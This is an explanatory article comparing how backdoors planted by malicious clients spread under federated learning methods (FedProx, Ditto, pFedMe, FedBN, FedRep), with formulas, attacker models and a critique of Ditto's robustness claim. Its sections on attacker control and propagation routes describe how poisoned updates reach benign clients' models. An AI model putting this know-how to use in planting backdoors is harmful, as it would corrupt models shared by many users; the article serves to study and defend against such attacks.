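# Backdoor attacks on personalised federated learning: Ditto, pFedMe, FedBN and FedRep compared with FedProx

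## Federated learning, FedProx and backdoor attacks

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed model to a central server, which merges these models into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the most useful training data (what people type, which photos they look at) is often private.

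The server never receives the data behind an update, so it has to accept each update largely on trust. A dishonest participant can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the shared model give a wrong answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The flaw then reaches everyone who uses the shared model.

Personalised federated learning gives each participant its own model. Its designers wanted better accuracy for people whose data is unusual. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether it also has an unintended security benefit, since a backdoor might spread less easily between models that differ.

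### One round of training

The literature calls each participant a client and the shared model the global model. Training proceeds in rounds. In the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, a round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for a few passes, using stochastic gradient descent (many small changes to the model's weights, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of examples).
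3. Each client sends its new weights back.
4. The server takes a weighted average, in which clients with more data count for more.

The last step is the one that matters most for backdoors:

$$w_{\text{global}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ stands for the weights client $i$ returns, $n_i$ for the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ for the total over the clients in that round. If ten clients with 500 images each take part, each contributes a tenth of the result. The next round starts from the new $w_{\text{global}}$.

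McMahan and colleagues tested weight averaging on pairs of neural networks trained to classify digits. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights and then trained on different data, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. FedAvg starts all clients from the same global model in every round, so it meets the second condition. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, still lists FedAvg as the most widely used way to combine updates.

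### Non-IID data

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data is rarely IID, because people photograph different things and write the same letter differently. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID setting as one where the error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error on all clients' data.

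Most experimenters have to create these differences from an ordinary dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by label and divided them so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. The more common method today is to draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions. A parameter α controls how much the mixes vary. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* that a very large α gives all clients the same mix, while an α near zero leaves each client with a single class.

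Hsu and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and in 2019 found that FedAvg's accuracy dropped as α shrank. In one configuration it fell to around 35%, but adding momentum to the server's update rule kept it above 75%, so part of the drop came from the optimiser rather than the skew itself. Papers use different values of α, so "non-IID" can mean different degrees of skew. Qin and colleagues set α to 0.5, which *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats as severe. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) used a milder 0.9.

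Yu and colleagues tested whether individual clients benefit from taking part. They trained a global next-word predictor on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users and compared it, for each user, with a model trained only on that user's posts. The global model was worse for 7,377 users (9.22%). On CIFAR-10, it was worse for only one client in a hundred.

In more recent experiments, whether the global or local models scored higher depended on how the data was split among clients. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, gave each of 100 clients two CIFAR-10 classes. FedAvg's global model scored 31.05% on the clients' own data, while models that clients trained alone scored 85.71%. This gap slightly overstates how good the local models are, since each only has to tell two classes apart and random guessing would get half right. Under a Dirichlet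 label skew, the order reversed, with 62.31% for the global model and 48.39% for local training.

Client drift causes the bad case. During local training, each client moves towards the weights that suit its own data, and the average of these weights may not suit any client. Further local training quickly fixes this. In the two-class experiment, clients that continued training from the global model reached 87.96% accuracy on their own data, but the same models reached only 17.48% on all clients' data combined. Personalised methods try to keep the high accuracy on each client's own data without giving up all the benefits of sharing.

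### FedProx

FedProx is an earlier and more modest response to the same problem. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, wanted to stabilise training when clients differ, both in their data and in their hardware. FedAvg as usually run drops devices that are too slow to finish their share of the work. FedProx accepts their unfinished work, and it also changes what each client minimises. In place of its own error $f_i(w)$ alone, client $i$ minimises

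$$f_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{\text{global}}\rVert^2$$

The added part, called the proximal term, sums the squared differences between the client's weights and those of the global model that the server sent at the start of the round. λ sets the term's strength (Li and colleagues write it as μ). The term's gradient is $\lambda(w - w_{\text{global}})$, so the pull back towards the global model gets stronger as the client moves further from it.

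A one-weight example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a client's error is $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, which is smallest at $w=a$. With the proximal term, the minimum moves to

$$w = \frac{a + \lambda w_{\text{global}}}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 the client ends up halfway between the global model and its own optimum. At λ = 0.1 it moves about 91% of the way to its optimum, and at λ = 0 it reaches it, as in FedAvg. Real networks have millions of weights and no such simple formula, but λ has the same role.

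In 2018 Li and colleagues reported that FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in their most heterogeneous settings. That gain combines the effects of the proximal term and of keeping slow devices' work. They also found that the proximal term can slow training when the data is IID. In 2025 Hussaini and colleagues classed FedProx among the methods that help the global model converge but do not directly address accuracy on individual clients' data.

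In FedProx, a client's own weights $w_i$ last for one round. The server then averages them with the other clients' weights, and the client starts again from the average. No layer stays private, and every client makes its predictions with the same global model. FedProx is a useful baseline because it has the kind of penalty that Ditto and pFedMe use to tie a personalised model to the shared one, but no personalised model for the penalty to act on.

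### Encoder, head and batch normalisation

Some personalised methods keep part of the network on the client, so the role of each part matters. An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a class. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) uses a small network whose encoder produces 1,280 features, $h$. The head is a single linear layer, $z = Wh + b$, that computes a score for each of ten classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The head holds only 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters (1.32%), but it is the only part that links features to class labels.

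Batch normalisation (BN) layers sit between the other layers of many encoders and keep the numbers flowing through them in a steady range. Each BN layer subtracts a mean from its input and divides by a standard deviation, then stretches and shifts the result:

$$\text{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and keeps running averages of them, μ and σ², for use at prediction time. This μ is unrelated to Li and colleagues' coefficient. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Gradient descent learns γ and β like any other weights. The values of μ, σ², γ and β all depend on the client's data, so a client with mostly dark photographs will arrive at different values from one with mostly bright ones. In plain FedAvg, the server averages these values along with the rest of the model.

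### What a backdoor is and how to measure it

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that performs well on ordinary inputs but outputs a label the attacker chose whenever a secret pattern is present. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen label is the target label. A trigger can be a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image or something that occurs naturally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

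Other poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse across the board, or to stop training from converging at all. Whoever runs the server can notice that by checking accuracy on a test set. The same check tells them almost nothing about a backdoor, since the test set contains no triggers. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's 2026 experiments, backdoors planted by 30%, 50% and 100% of the clients succeeded on 21.9%, 31.3% and 54.7% of triggered inputs, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. (Their clients trained only the head on top of a frozen encoder, so these success rates are a poor guide to attacks on whole networks.)

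Measuring a backdoor therefore takes two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. If testers stamp the trigger on 1,000 images and the model assigns 750 of them to the target label, the ASR is 75%.

Even a model with no backdoor usually has an ASR above zero. Suppose the 1,000 images come equally from ten classes. An accurate model with no backdoor will assign about 100 of them to the target label because they belong there, which gives an ASR near 10%. In the 75% case, the backdoor therefore accounts for about 650 of the 900 images that belong elsewhere, or 72%. If testers leave out images of the target class, the baseline falls to the model's ordinary rate of misclassifying other images as that class, which is much lower. An ASR of 10% can therefore mean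 complete protection when target-class images are included, but a partly successful attack when they are left out.

Personalisation complicates evaluation because there is no longer a single model to test. Qin and colleagues measure clean accuracy with each client's own model. For most of their attacks, they measure ASR on the test data of every client except the attacker. This is the right population because the attacker's own model will have the backdoor anyway.

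### What the attacker controls

Researchers distinguish two kinds of attacker by how much of a client they control. A black-box attacker can alter only the client's training data, which the client's software then trains on as normal. *FAROS* (2026) adds that such an attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule, its defences or the state of other clients. A white-box attacker also controls the training itself and the update that the client sends. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can change training settings, edit the weights before submission and adapt from one round to the next. This attacker still cannot control how the server combines updates or how benign clients train.

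The extra control can greatly reduce the number of compromised clients an attacker needs. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, a white-box attacker needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while a black-box attacker, who could only poison data, needed 400. In later work, Qin and colleagues still consider the black-box attack the more practical threat because it needs no access to the device's software, and *FAROS* also describes it as realistic.

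A black-box attacker's client applies FedProx's proximal term like any other client, so the penalty restrains the poisoned update as much as the honest ones. A white-box attacker can leave the term out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not verify that a client has trained correctly.

### From one client to the average

Rewriting FedAvg's formula in terms of changes shows what happens to a poisoned update once it arrives:

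$$w_{\text{global}}^{\text{new}} = w_{\text{global}} + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(w_i - w_{\text{global}})$$

When the server averages updates from ten clients of equal size, the attacker's change enters the global model at a tenth of its strength. Benign clients hold no triggered images, so their training does not directly counteract the backdoor, though it does overwrite it in time. In experiments from *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, the backdoor faded once the attack stopped and clean updates came to dominate. It faded more slowly when the server applied only a small part of each round's average change. But federated models often keep training while in use, so an attacker whose client stays enrolled can expect more chances to submit malicious updates.

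The server could try to screen updates, but non-IID data makes this hard because honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates. Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of outliers. When Yu and colleagues used one such rule, replacing the average with the median, the Reddit model became worse than a locally trained model for 52.15% of users.

In FedAvg and FedProx, every client predicts with the averaged model, so anything that changes the average affects every client's predictions. Under Ditto and pFedMe, each client predicts with its own model, which is tied to the shared one only by a penalty. Under FedBN and FedRep, each client keeps some layers local. A poisoned update still reaches the average in all four methods. What determines whether it then affects another client's own model?

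## What each method shares and what it keeps on the client

How far a poisoned update can spread depends on how a client's own model is linked to the averaged model. Qin and colleagues sort personalised methods into two groups by this link. They call Ditto and pFedMe full model-sharing methods, because clients share every layer of a global model while also keeping their own model. They call FedBN and FedRep partial model-sharing methods.

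Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, a paper on attacking personalised methods, write both groups as optimisation problems, which makes the difference easy to see. Let $\theta_i$ be the personalised model of client $i$. Full model-sharing, with the squared penalty that Ditto and pFedMe use, is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n} \sum_i \Big[ f_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - w_{\text{global}}\rVert^2 \Big]$$

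Partial model-sharing has no penalty. It has a constraint instead:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n} \sum_i f_i(\theta_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i[k] = w_{\text{global}}[k] \ \text{ for every shared weight } k$$

Ditto and pFedMe let any weight in a client's model differ from the global model, but they add a penalty for the difference to the client's training loss. In FedBN and FedRep, the shared weights are identical on every client, and the remaining weights can differ without penalty.

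The number of private weights is clearly a poor guide to how well a method resists backdoors. Every weight of a Ditto client's personal model is private, whereas a FedRep client would keep only the head private, or 1.32% of the small image network described earlier. Yet Qin and colleagues describe partial sharing (FedRep) as more personalised than full sharing (Ditto), and in 2023 they found the partial methods far more resistant to backdoors. Fan and colleagues have since built an attack that gets past those methods. This section therefore goes through what each method does in a round.

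### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, give each client two complete models. One is a copy of the global model, which the client trains and sends back. The other is the personalised model, which it uses for its own predictions. The personalised model minimises

$$f_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best global model, usually the one that minimises the weighted average of all clients' errors. Nobody knows $w^*$ during training, so the clients use the current global model in its place. A round goes as follows:

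1. The server picks some clients and sends them $w_{\text{global}}$.
2. Each of these clients trains a copy on its own data, as in FedAvg.
3. Each client then loads the personalised model it saved the last time it took part, and updates it for a few steps with $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,[\nabla f_i(\theta_i) + \lambda(\theta_i - w_{\text{global}})]$, where η is the step size.
4. The client sends the server the change it made to the copy in step 2. It keeps $\theta_i$.
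5. The server averages the changes.

Step 4 uses nothing from step 3. Li, Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the global model trains exactly as it would without personalisation and Ditto sends the server no extra information. But an attacker who can backdoor FedAvg's global model can also backdoor Ditto's with the same update, so any protection has to come from step 3.

A malicious update reaches a benign client there through the term $\lambda(\theta_i - w_{\text{global}})$, which pulls every weight of the personalised model towards the poisoned average. The one-weight example from the previous section gives a feel for the size of this pull. If the attacker shifts the global weight by δ, the client's best personalised weight shifts by

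$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\delta$$

This is about 9% of the attacker's shift at λ = 0.1 and half of it at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the client is safe but trains alone, so it gets nothing from the other clients.

Ditto's penalty has the same form as FedProx's, but λ affects security differently. In FedProx, a higher λ restrains the updates that clients send, including a black-box attacker's. In Ditto, it doesn't affect those updates but keeps the victim's personal model closer to the averaged model, including any backdoor in it.

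Descriptions of Ditto differ on which version of the global model the personal model is pulled towards, and this could matter for a backdoor. In the algorithm of Li, Hu and colleagues, it is the version received from the server. Fan and colleagues note that, in practice, personalised methods may first train the global model locally and then use the updated version as the reference. The client would then have trained the reference on clean data, which may have weakened the backdoor before the pull begins.

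Li, Hu and colleagues also describe a simpler variant, in which clients fit their personalised models to the global model only after it has finished training. Clients then don't have to store anything between rounds, but each personalised model depends only on the final global model, including any backdoor it contains. When clients train both models together, the personalised model is also influenced by earlier global models, which may predate the backdoor.

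### pFedMe

Ditto's personalised models have no influence on the global model. In pFedMe they do. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, replace each client's error $f_i$ with

$$F_i(w) = \min_{\theta}\Big\{ f_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - w\rVert^2 \Big\}$$

and look for the $w$ that minimises the average of $F_i$ over all clients. Mathematicians call $F_i$ the Moreau envelope of $f_i$. Its value is low if there is a good model for client $i$ somewhere near $w$, even if $w$ itself is a bad model for that client. The θ that achieves the minimum is the client's personalised model, $\theta_i$.

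The gradient of this function is

$$\nabla F_i(w) = \lambda\,(w - \theta_i)$$

so a client that has found its personalised model also knows which way to move the global weights: towards that model. In the one-weight example, where $f_i(w) = \frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, the envelope works out as

$$F_i(w) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(w-a)^2$$

The minimum is still at $a$, but at λ = 1 the curve is half as steep. The client pulls less strongly toward its own optimum because $\theta_i$ can cover part of the distance.

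In each round:

1. The server sends $w_{\text{global}}$ to all clients, and each makes a local copy $w_i$.
2. The client draws a batch of its data and takes several gradient steps to find a $\theta_i$ that roughly minimises the penalised error around $w_i$.
3. It moves its local copy towards the result: $w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\lambda(w_i - \theta_i)$. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
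4. The server picks some of the clients at random, and these send $w_i$. No client sends $\theta_i$.
5. The server sets the new global model to $(1-\beta)\,w_{\text{global}} + \beta\,\bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the plain average of the copies it received. With β = 1 the new model is simply that average.

Step 3 moves the copy a fraction ηλ of the way to the personalised model, including on a black-box attacker's client. The poisoned data shapes the attacker's $\theta_i$, which the penalty holds near $w_i$, and only part of the difference gets into the copy that the client sends. The same kind of penalty then pulls a benign client's $\theta_i$ towards a poisoned model. A black-box backdoor therefore has to pass through the penalty on both the attacker's and the victim's clients in pFedMe, but only on the attacker's in FedProx and only on the victim's in Ditto. A white-box attacker can avoid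 any penalty on its own client in all three methods.

In other respects pFedMe exposes benign clients more than Ditto does. All pFedMe clients run steps 2 and 3 in every round, even those the server doesn't pick, so each new average reaches every client at once. A Ditto client updates its personalised model only when it takes part. If a pFedMe client solves step 2 exactly, the result depends only on its data and its current $w_i$, so no saved model from cleaner rounds slows the backdoor down.

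Dinh and colleagues recommend a large λ for clients with unreliable data, which gain most from the other clients, and a small λ for clients with plenty of useful data. However, when the error function is not convex, as is usually the case with neural networks, they derive the gradient formula only for λ greater than $2L$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient of $f_i$ can change. A smaller λ, which ties a client's model more weakly to the global model, can still be used, but without that guarantee.

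### FedBN

Ditto and pFedMe treat all layers alike. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) singles out the batch normalisation (BN) layers because of a kind of non-IID data it calls feature shift. For example, several hospitals may see a similar mix of cancers but use different scanners, so their images differ in intensity and contrast. BN layers store the kind of information that differs between these hospitals' images.

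In FedBN, each client trains the whole network, including the BN layers, on its own data. At the end of a round, the server averages every layer except the BN layers, and each client combines the averaged layers with its own values of μ, σ², γ and β. FedBN uses no penalty or second model, and it adds no hyperparameters to tune.

Li, Zhang and colleagues motivate this with a toy model, $\cos(wx)$, in which BN is just a scaling factor γ. When two clients with differently spread data average both $w$ and γ, the averaged model has a high error. When they average only $w$ and the first client keeps its own γ, the model works well for that client, because its own γ suits its data better than an averaged one.

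The private weights, γ and β, make up only 5,632 of the roughly 14.2 million learned weights (0.04%) in the six-layer network that Li, Zhang and colleagues use for digits. All the other weights, including the head, come from the average. A malicious update can therefore alter both the filters that respond to a trigger and the head weights that turn this response into the target label, and every benign client will install both. The attacker can't set the BN scaling between the filters and the head, however. Each benign client fitted its BN values to clean images, so the signal from a trigger may reach the next layer stronger or weaker than it did on the attacker's client.

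This should disrupt a backdoor more when the clients' BN values differ more, for example among hospitals with different scanners. In a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10, all the photographs come from one source and clients differ only in their mix of classes, so their BN values may be more similar.

New clients are another weak point. A client that joins during training receives the averaged layers and learns its own BN values. For a client outside the federation that only wants to use the model, Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the existing clients' γ and β and computing μ and σ² from the new client's data. They were addressing accuracy, not security, but that average would include the attacker's γ and β, and the new client would have no learned weights of its own.

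### FedRep

In Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, the private part is at the end of the network. They assume that clients can agree on useful features and mostly disagree about labels. FedRep therefore has one shared encoder φ and a private head $h_i$ for each client:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{h_i}\ f_i(h_i, \phi)$$

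Because of the inner minimum, the objective measures an encoder by each client's loss after fitting the best possible head. Collins and colleagues analyse a linear version of the problem to show why this helps. In this version, the best single model for all clients uses the average of their ideal heads, so its error grows with the differences between those heads, while private heads can reduce the error to zero.

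The order of training in a round follows from the formula:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current encoder.
2. Each client loads the head it saved the last time it took part, freezes the encoder, and trains the head on its own data.
3. It then freezes the head and trains the encoder.
4. It sends the encoder to the server and keeps the head.
5. The server averages the encoders.

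FedRep trains the head much more than the encoder in some configurations. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, Collins and colleagues trained the head for ten passes over the data and the encoder for one. FedPer, an older method, also keeps the heads private but trains both parts at the same time and for the same number of passes.

In FedRep, the attacker's head never leaves the attacker's client, so the attacker can't directly train other clients' heads to associate a trigger with the target label and can influence them only through the shared encoder. A benign client's head is trained only on clean images, and it will give a triggered image the target label only if the encoder produces features that the head already associates with the target class. FedBN shares the head but keeps the BN layers on the client, whereas FedRep shares the encoder's BN weights, so the two methods restrict different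 parts of the model that an attacker could use to spread a backdoor.

Collins and colleagues had the server choose a tenth of the clients for each round, so each client trains its head about once every ten rounds. If a client downloads the newest encoder to make predictions in the meantime, it pairs that encoder with a head fitted to an older one. Features from a recent attack can then affect its predictions before the client retrains its head.

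A new client is better off than in FedBN because it only has to train a head on the finished encoder, using its own clean data, to have the same private part as every other client. The server is worse off because it holds an encoder but no head, so it can't check clean accuracy on a test set without first training a head.

### The routes side by side

The table compares the four methods with FedProx. "The average" means whatever the server computed from the clients' latest updates.

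| Method | What the client sends | What stays on the client | How the client's own model depends on the average | Route of a malicious update to a benign client's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx (reference) | The whole model, trained with the proximal term | Nothing | It is the average | Direct: the client predicts with the poisoned weights |
| Ditto | The change in a whole model, trained without a penalty | A second whole model | A penalty pulls every weight towards the average | Through the penalty, in rounds where the client takes part |
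| pFedMe | A local copy of the global model, moved towards the personalised model | The personalised model | A penalty pulls every weight towards the local copy, which starts each round as the average | Through the penalty, in every round |
| FedBN | All layers except BN | μ, σ², γ and β | All other layers, including the head, are the average | Through the encoder's other layers and the head, with the client's own scaling in between |
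| FedRep | The encoder | The head | The encoder is the average, and the client fits its head to it | Through the encoder's features only |

### The trouble with "personalised FedProx"

By the definitions above, FedProx is not a personalised method. The Ditto paper, which has the same first author as the FedProx paper, Tian Li, says that FedProx "produces a single global model". Qin and colleagues also did not include FedProx among the six personalised methods they tested (the four discussed here, fine-tuning, and FedEM, which mixes several shared models in proportions that each client chooses). Fan and colleagues, however, count FedProx as full model-sharing and report attack success on its "personalized models" next to those of Ditto and pFedMe.

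At the end of local training, before the server averages the models, each FedProx client holds a copy fitted to its own data, which could serve as its personalised model. The client trains this copy by minimising its error plus the proximal term, just as a Ditto client trains its personalised model. The FedProx client starts from the global model each round, while the Ditto client continues from its saved model. If the error function were convex and both clients minimised this sum exactly, they would end up with identical weights. Evaluating the local copy is therefore very close to testing Ditto with FedProx training the global model. Li, Hu and colleagues mention this combination as a legitimate way to run Ditto.

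Fine-tuning is the other common way to get a personalised model out of FedProx. In their 2021 comparison, Collins and colleagues list "FedProx" and "FedProx+FT" as separate methods. In FedProx+FT, each client trains only the head of the finished global model on its own data for ten passes. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients holding two classes each, FedProx had a clean accuracy of 39.92% without fine-tuning, far below Ditto (85.39%) and FedRep (87.70%). Fine-tuning raised it to 85.81%, about level with both.

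Fine-tuning only the head makes FedProx resemble FedRep, with an averaged encoder and a private head. However, the fine-tuned head starts from a shared head that may already connect the trigger to the target label, whereas a FedRep head is never averaged. Still, "personalised FedProx" could mean a model much like Ditto's or one much like FedRep's, so it could fall on either side of the split between full and partial sharing.

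This affects backdoor results at least as much as accuracy. Both kinds of personalised FedProx train further on clean data after the last averaging step, which tends to weaken a backdoor. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the ASR was about 90% for the global models of FedProx, Ditto and pFedMe but typically 60% to 80% for the personalised ones. A study that uses the lower figure for FedProx will find little difference between FedProx and Ditto, mainly because personalised FedProx closely resembles Ditto. The right baseline for judging whether personalisation helps is the ASR of the averaged model, since that is the model a FedProx client uses.

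## What Ditto's 2021 robustness claim covers

The full title of the 2021 Ditto paper includes the words "fair and robust", and some researchers have since treated Ditto as a defence against backdoors. Zhang, Guo and Gong, for example, test it in *pFedSAM* as one of seven widely used defences. The Ditto paper defines both words narrowly. A method is fair if benign clients all get similar accuracy, and its robustness is the average test accuracy on benign clients after training under attack (Definition 1).

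Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) explain this choice in a footnote to *Federated Multi-Task Learning for Competing Constraints*, an early version of the paper. They focus on attacks against the main learning task, "as opposed to backdoor attacks". Accuracy on benign clients is a sensible measure of the damage from attacks on the main task.

### Three attacks on accuracy

Li and colleagues test three attacks:

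- **Label poisoning.** Malicious clients train on data with randomly changed labels. This is a black-box attack.
- **Random updates.** Malicious clients send random numbers in place of trained weights.
- **Model replacement.** Malicious clients train on corrupted data and scale up the resulting update so that it dominates the average.

The last of these uses the same scaling as model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced to deliver a backdoor. Li and colleagues apply it without a trigger or target label, so it is not a backdoor test, though it is easy to mistake for one.

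The Ditto paper tested the attacks on five datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 205 clients), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing, 500 clients), CelebA (celebrity photographs, 515 clients), Vehicle (vehicle sensor readings, 23 clients) and StackOverflow (programming questions, 400 clients). It also tested a more skewed split of FEMNIST. For label poisoning and random updates, 20%, 50% or 80% of clients were malicious. For model replacement, the share ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on the dataset. These shares are large for backdoor research. Qin and colleagues, for example, used one malicious client out of 100 on CIFAR-10.

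### The six-point lead

Ditto was 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust baseline, averaged over all datasets and attacks. The baselines were mostly robust aggregation rules, which give every client the same global model.

Ditto's lead varied widely between datasets. On StackOverflow, it averaged about 32% over the nine attack settings, against 15% for FedMGDA+, a baseline that combines normalised updates with a fairness objective. But Ditto had almost the same lead with no attackers (31.7% against 15.5%), so most of the gap comes from personalisation suiting the data, not from resisting attacks. On CelebA, FedMGDA+ did slightly better, averaging about 77% to Ditto's 75%. When 20% of CelebA clients used model replacement, taking the median of the updates gave 87.0%, while Ditto reached 68.9%.

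Comparing Ditto with clients that train alone helps explain its results. The table gives average accuracy on benign clients. Ditto's figures use the best single λ for each setting, which Li and colleagues chose knowing which clients were benign.

| Dataset | Global model, no attack | Local training, no attack | Ditto, no attack | Global model, 20% model replacement | Local training, 20% model replacement | Ditto, 20% model replacement |
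|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.6% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 55.1% | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 69.2% | 91.4% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Vehicle | 86.6% | 83.6% | 88.2% | 60.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% |

Without an attack, Ditto beats both the global model and local training. Under model replacement, it still does far better than the global model but is never more than about three points ahead of local training, which an attacker can't affect. Ditto therefore works against this attack mainly by letting clients rely on their own data.

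Clients keep more of the benefit of sharing when attacks are milder. When 20% of FEMNIST clients had randomly changed labels, Ditto scored 80.3%, the global model 77.3% and local training 62.0%. Even with 80% of clients corrupted this way, Ditto scored 67.2%, about six points above local training.

Other ways of training on clean local data can give similar protection. On FEMNIST, ordinary fine-tuning of the finished global model reached 65.5% under 20% model replacement, about the same as Ditto. The penalty was therefore not essential to that result, although Ditto did better than fine-tuning against milder attacks.

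### How the best λ depends on the attackers

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for choosing λ between the extremes of local training and a single global model. They analyse a problem in which each client estimates one number, such as the average temperature in its town. The true numbers vary between clients, with variance $\tau^2$ around a common centre. Each client has $n$ noisy readings with variance $s^2$, so its local estimate has an error variance of $s^2/n$.

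As in the one-weight example, the average over all clients gets a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and the client's own estimate gets the rest. The client's own estimate is noisy but aims at the right number. The average is less noisy but aims at the common centre. With no attackers, the λ that minimises the expected squared error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{s^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

Clients should rely on the average more when their own data is scarce or noisy, and less when clients differ more. If $s^2/n$ and $\tau^2$ are both 1, the best λ is 1, which puts the client halfway between its own estimate and the average. With ten times as many readings, the best λ is 0.1.

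To add attackers, Li and colleagues assume that a malicious client's number is also centred on the common value but has a larger variance, $\tau_a^2$. If there are $K$ clients and a share $q$ of them are malicious, their formula becomes

$$\lambda^* = \frac{s^2/n}{\tau^2 + \dfrac{q}{K-1}\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}$$

The best λ falls as the share of attackers rises or as the attackers' values become more extreme. With three malicious clients out of ten, $\tau_a^2 = 100$ and the other values as before, the best λ drops from 1 to 0.23, which cuts the weight on the average from 50% to 19%. If $\tau_a^2$ grows without limit, the best λ goes to zero and clients should train alone. Even when benign clients are all identical, the presence of any attackers makes a fully global model suboptimal.

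The experiments fit this pattern. On Fashion MNIST without an attack, accuracy was 94.6% with λ = 1 and 92.9% with λ = 0.1. When half of the clients used model replacement, it was 74.0% with λ = 1 and 87.3% with λ = 0.1.

However, the attackers' errors in this theory are independent and scatter around the right value, so they partly cancel out in the average. With 100 clients instead of ten, and still 30% of them malicious, the best λ is 0.77, not much below its value without attackers. But clients that collude on a backdoor push the weights in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel out even when there are more of them.

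The estimation problem also has no inputs, so an attacker has nothing to add a trigger to. Li and colleagues extend the result to linear regression, which does have inputs, but they assume that each client's data covers every direction in the input space equally. Changes to the weights of the same size then add the same error on ordinary data, whatever their direction. But a backdoor depends on some changes having a large effect on triggered inputs and almost none on ordinary ones. The formula can therefore guide the choice of λ for accuracy, but not for keeping a backdoor out.

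### Three meanings of "robust"

A claim that Ditto is robust could refer to any of these properties:

1. The clients' models stay accurate on ordinary inputs during an attack.
2. The global model has a low ASR.
3. The clients' personalised models have a low ASR.

Definition 1 covers only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it reveals little about a backdoor. Suppose a client's backdoored model classifies 780 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, and assigns 750 of the same 1,000 images to the target label after testers stamp a trigger on them. Its clean accuracy is 78% and its ASR is 75%. A second model, which has no backdoor, also classifies 780 ordinary images correctly but assigns only 100 of the triggered images to the target label. Both models get the same score under Definition 1. If the second model classified 770 ordinary images correctly, Definition 1 would rank the backdoored model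 as more robust.

These numbers are realistic. In 2023, Qin and colleagues measured 77.8% clean accuracy and a 76.8% attack success rate for Ditto in one of their CIFAR-10 tests.

Neither the Ditto paper nor its appendix reports an ASR for any attack. Every results table gives test accuracy and its standard deviation across clients. None of the three attacks has a target label, so there was no ASR to measure. The paper's conclusion lists backdoor attacks as future work, which is consistent with the footnote in the early version. Zhang and colleagues likewise credit Li and colleagues with a defence against attacks that corrupt a model's predictions, but not against backdoors.

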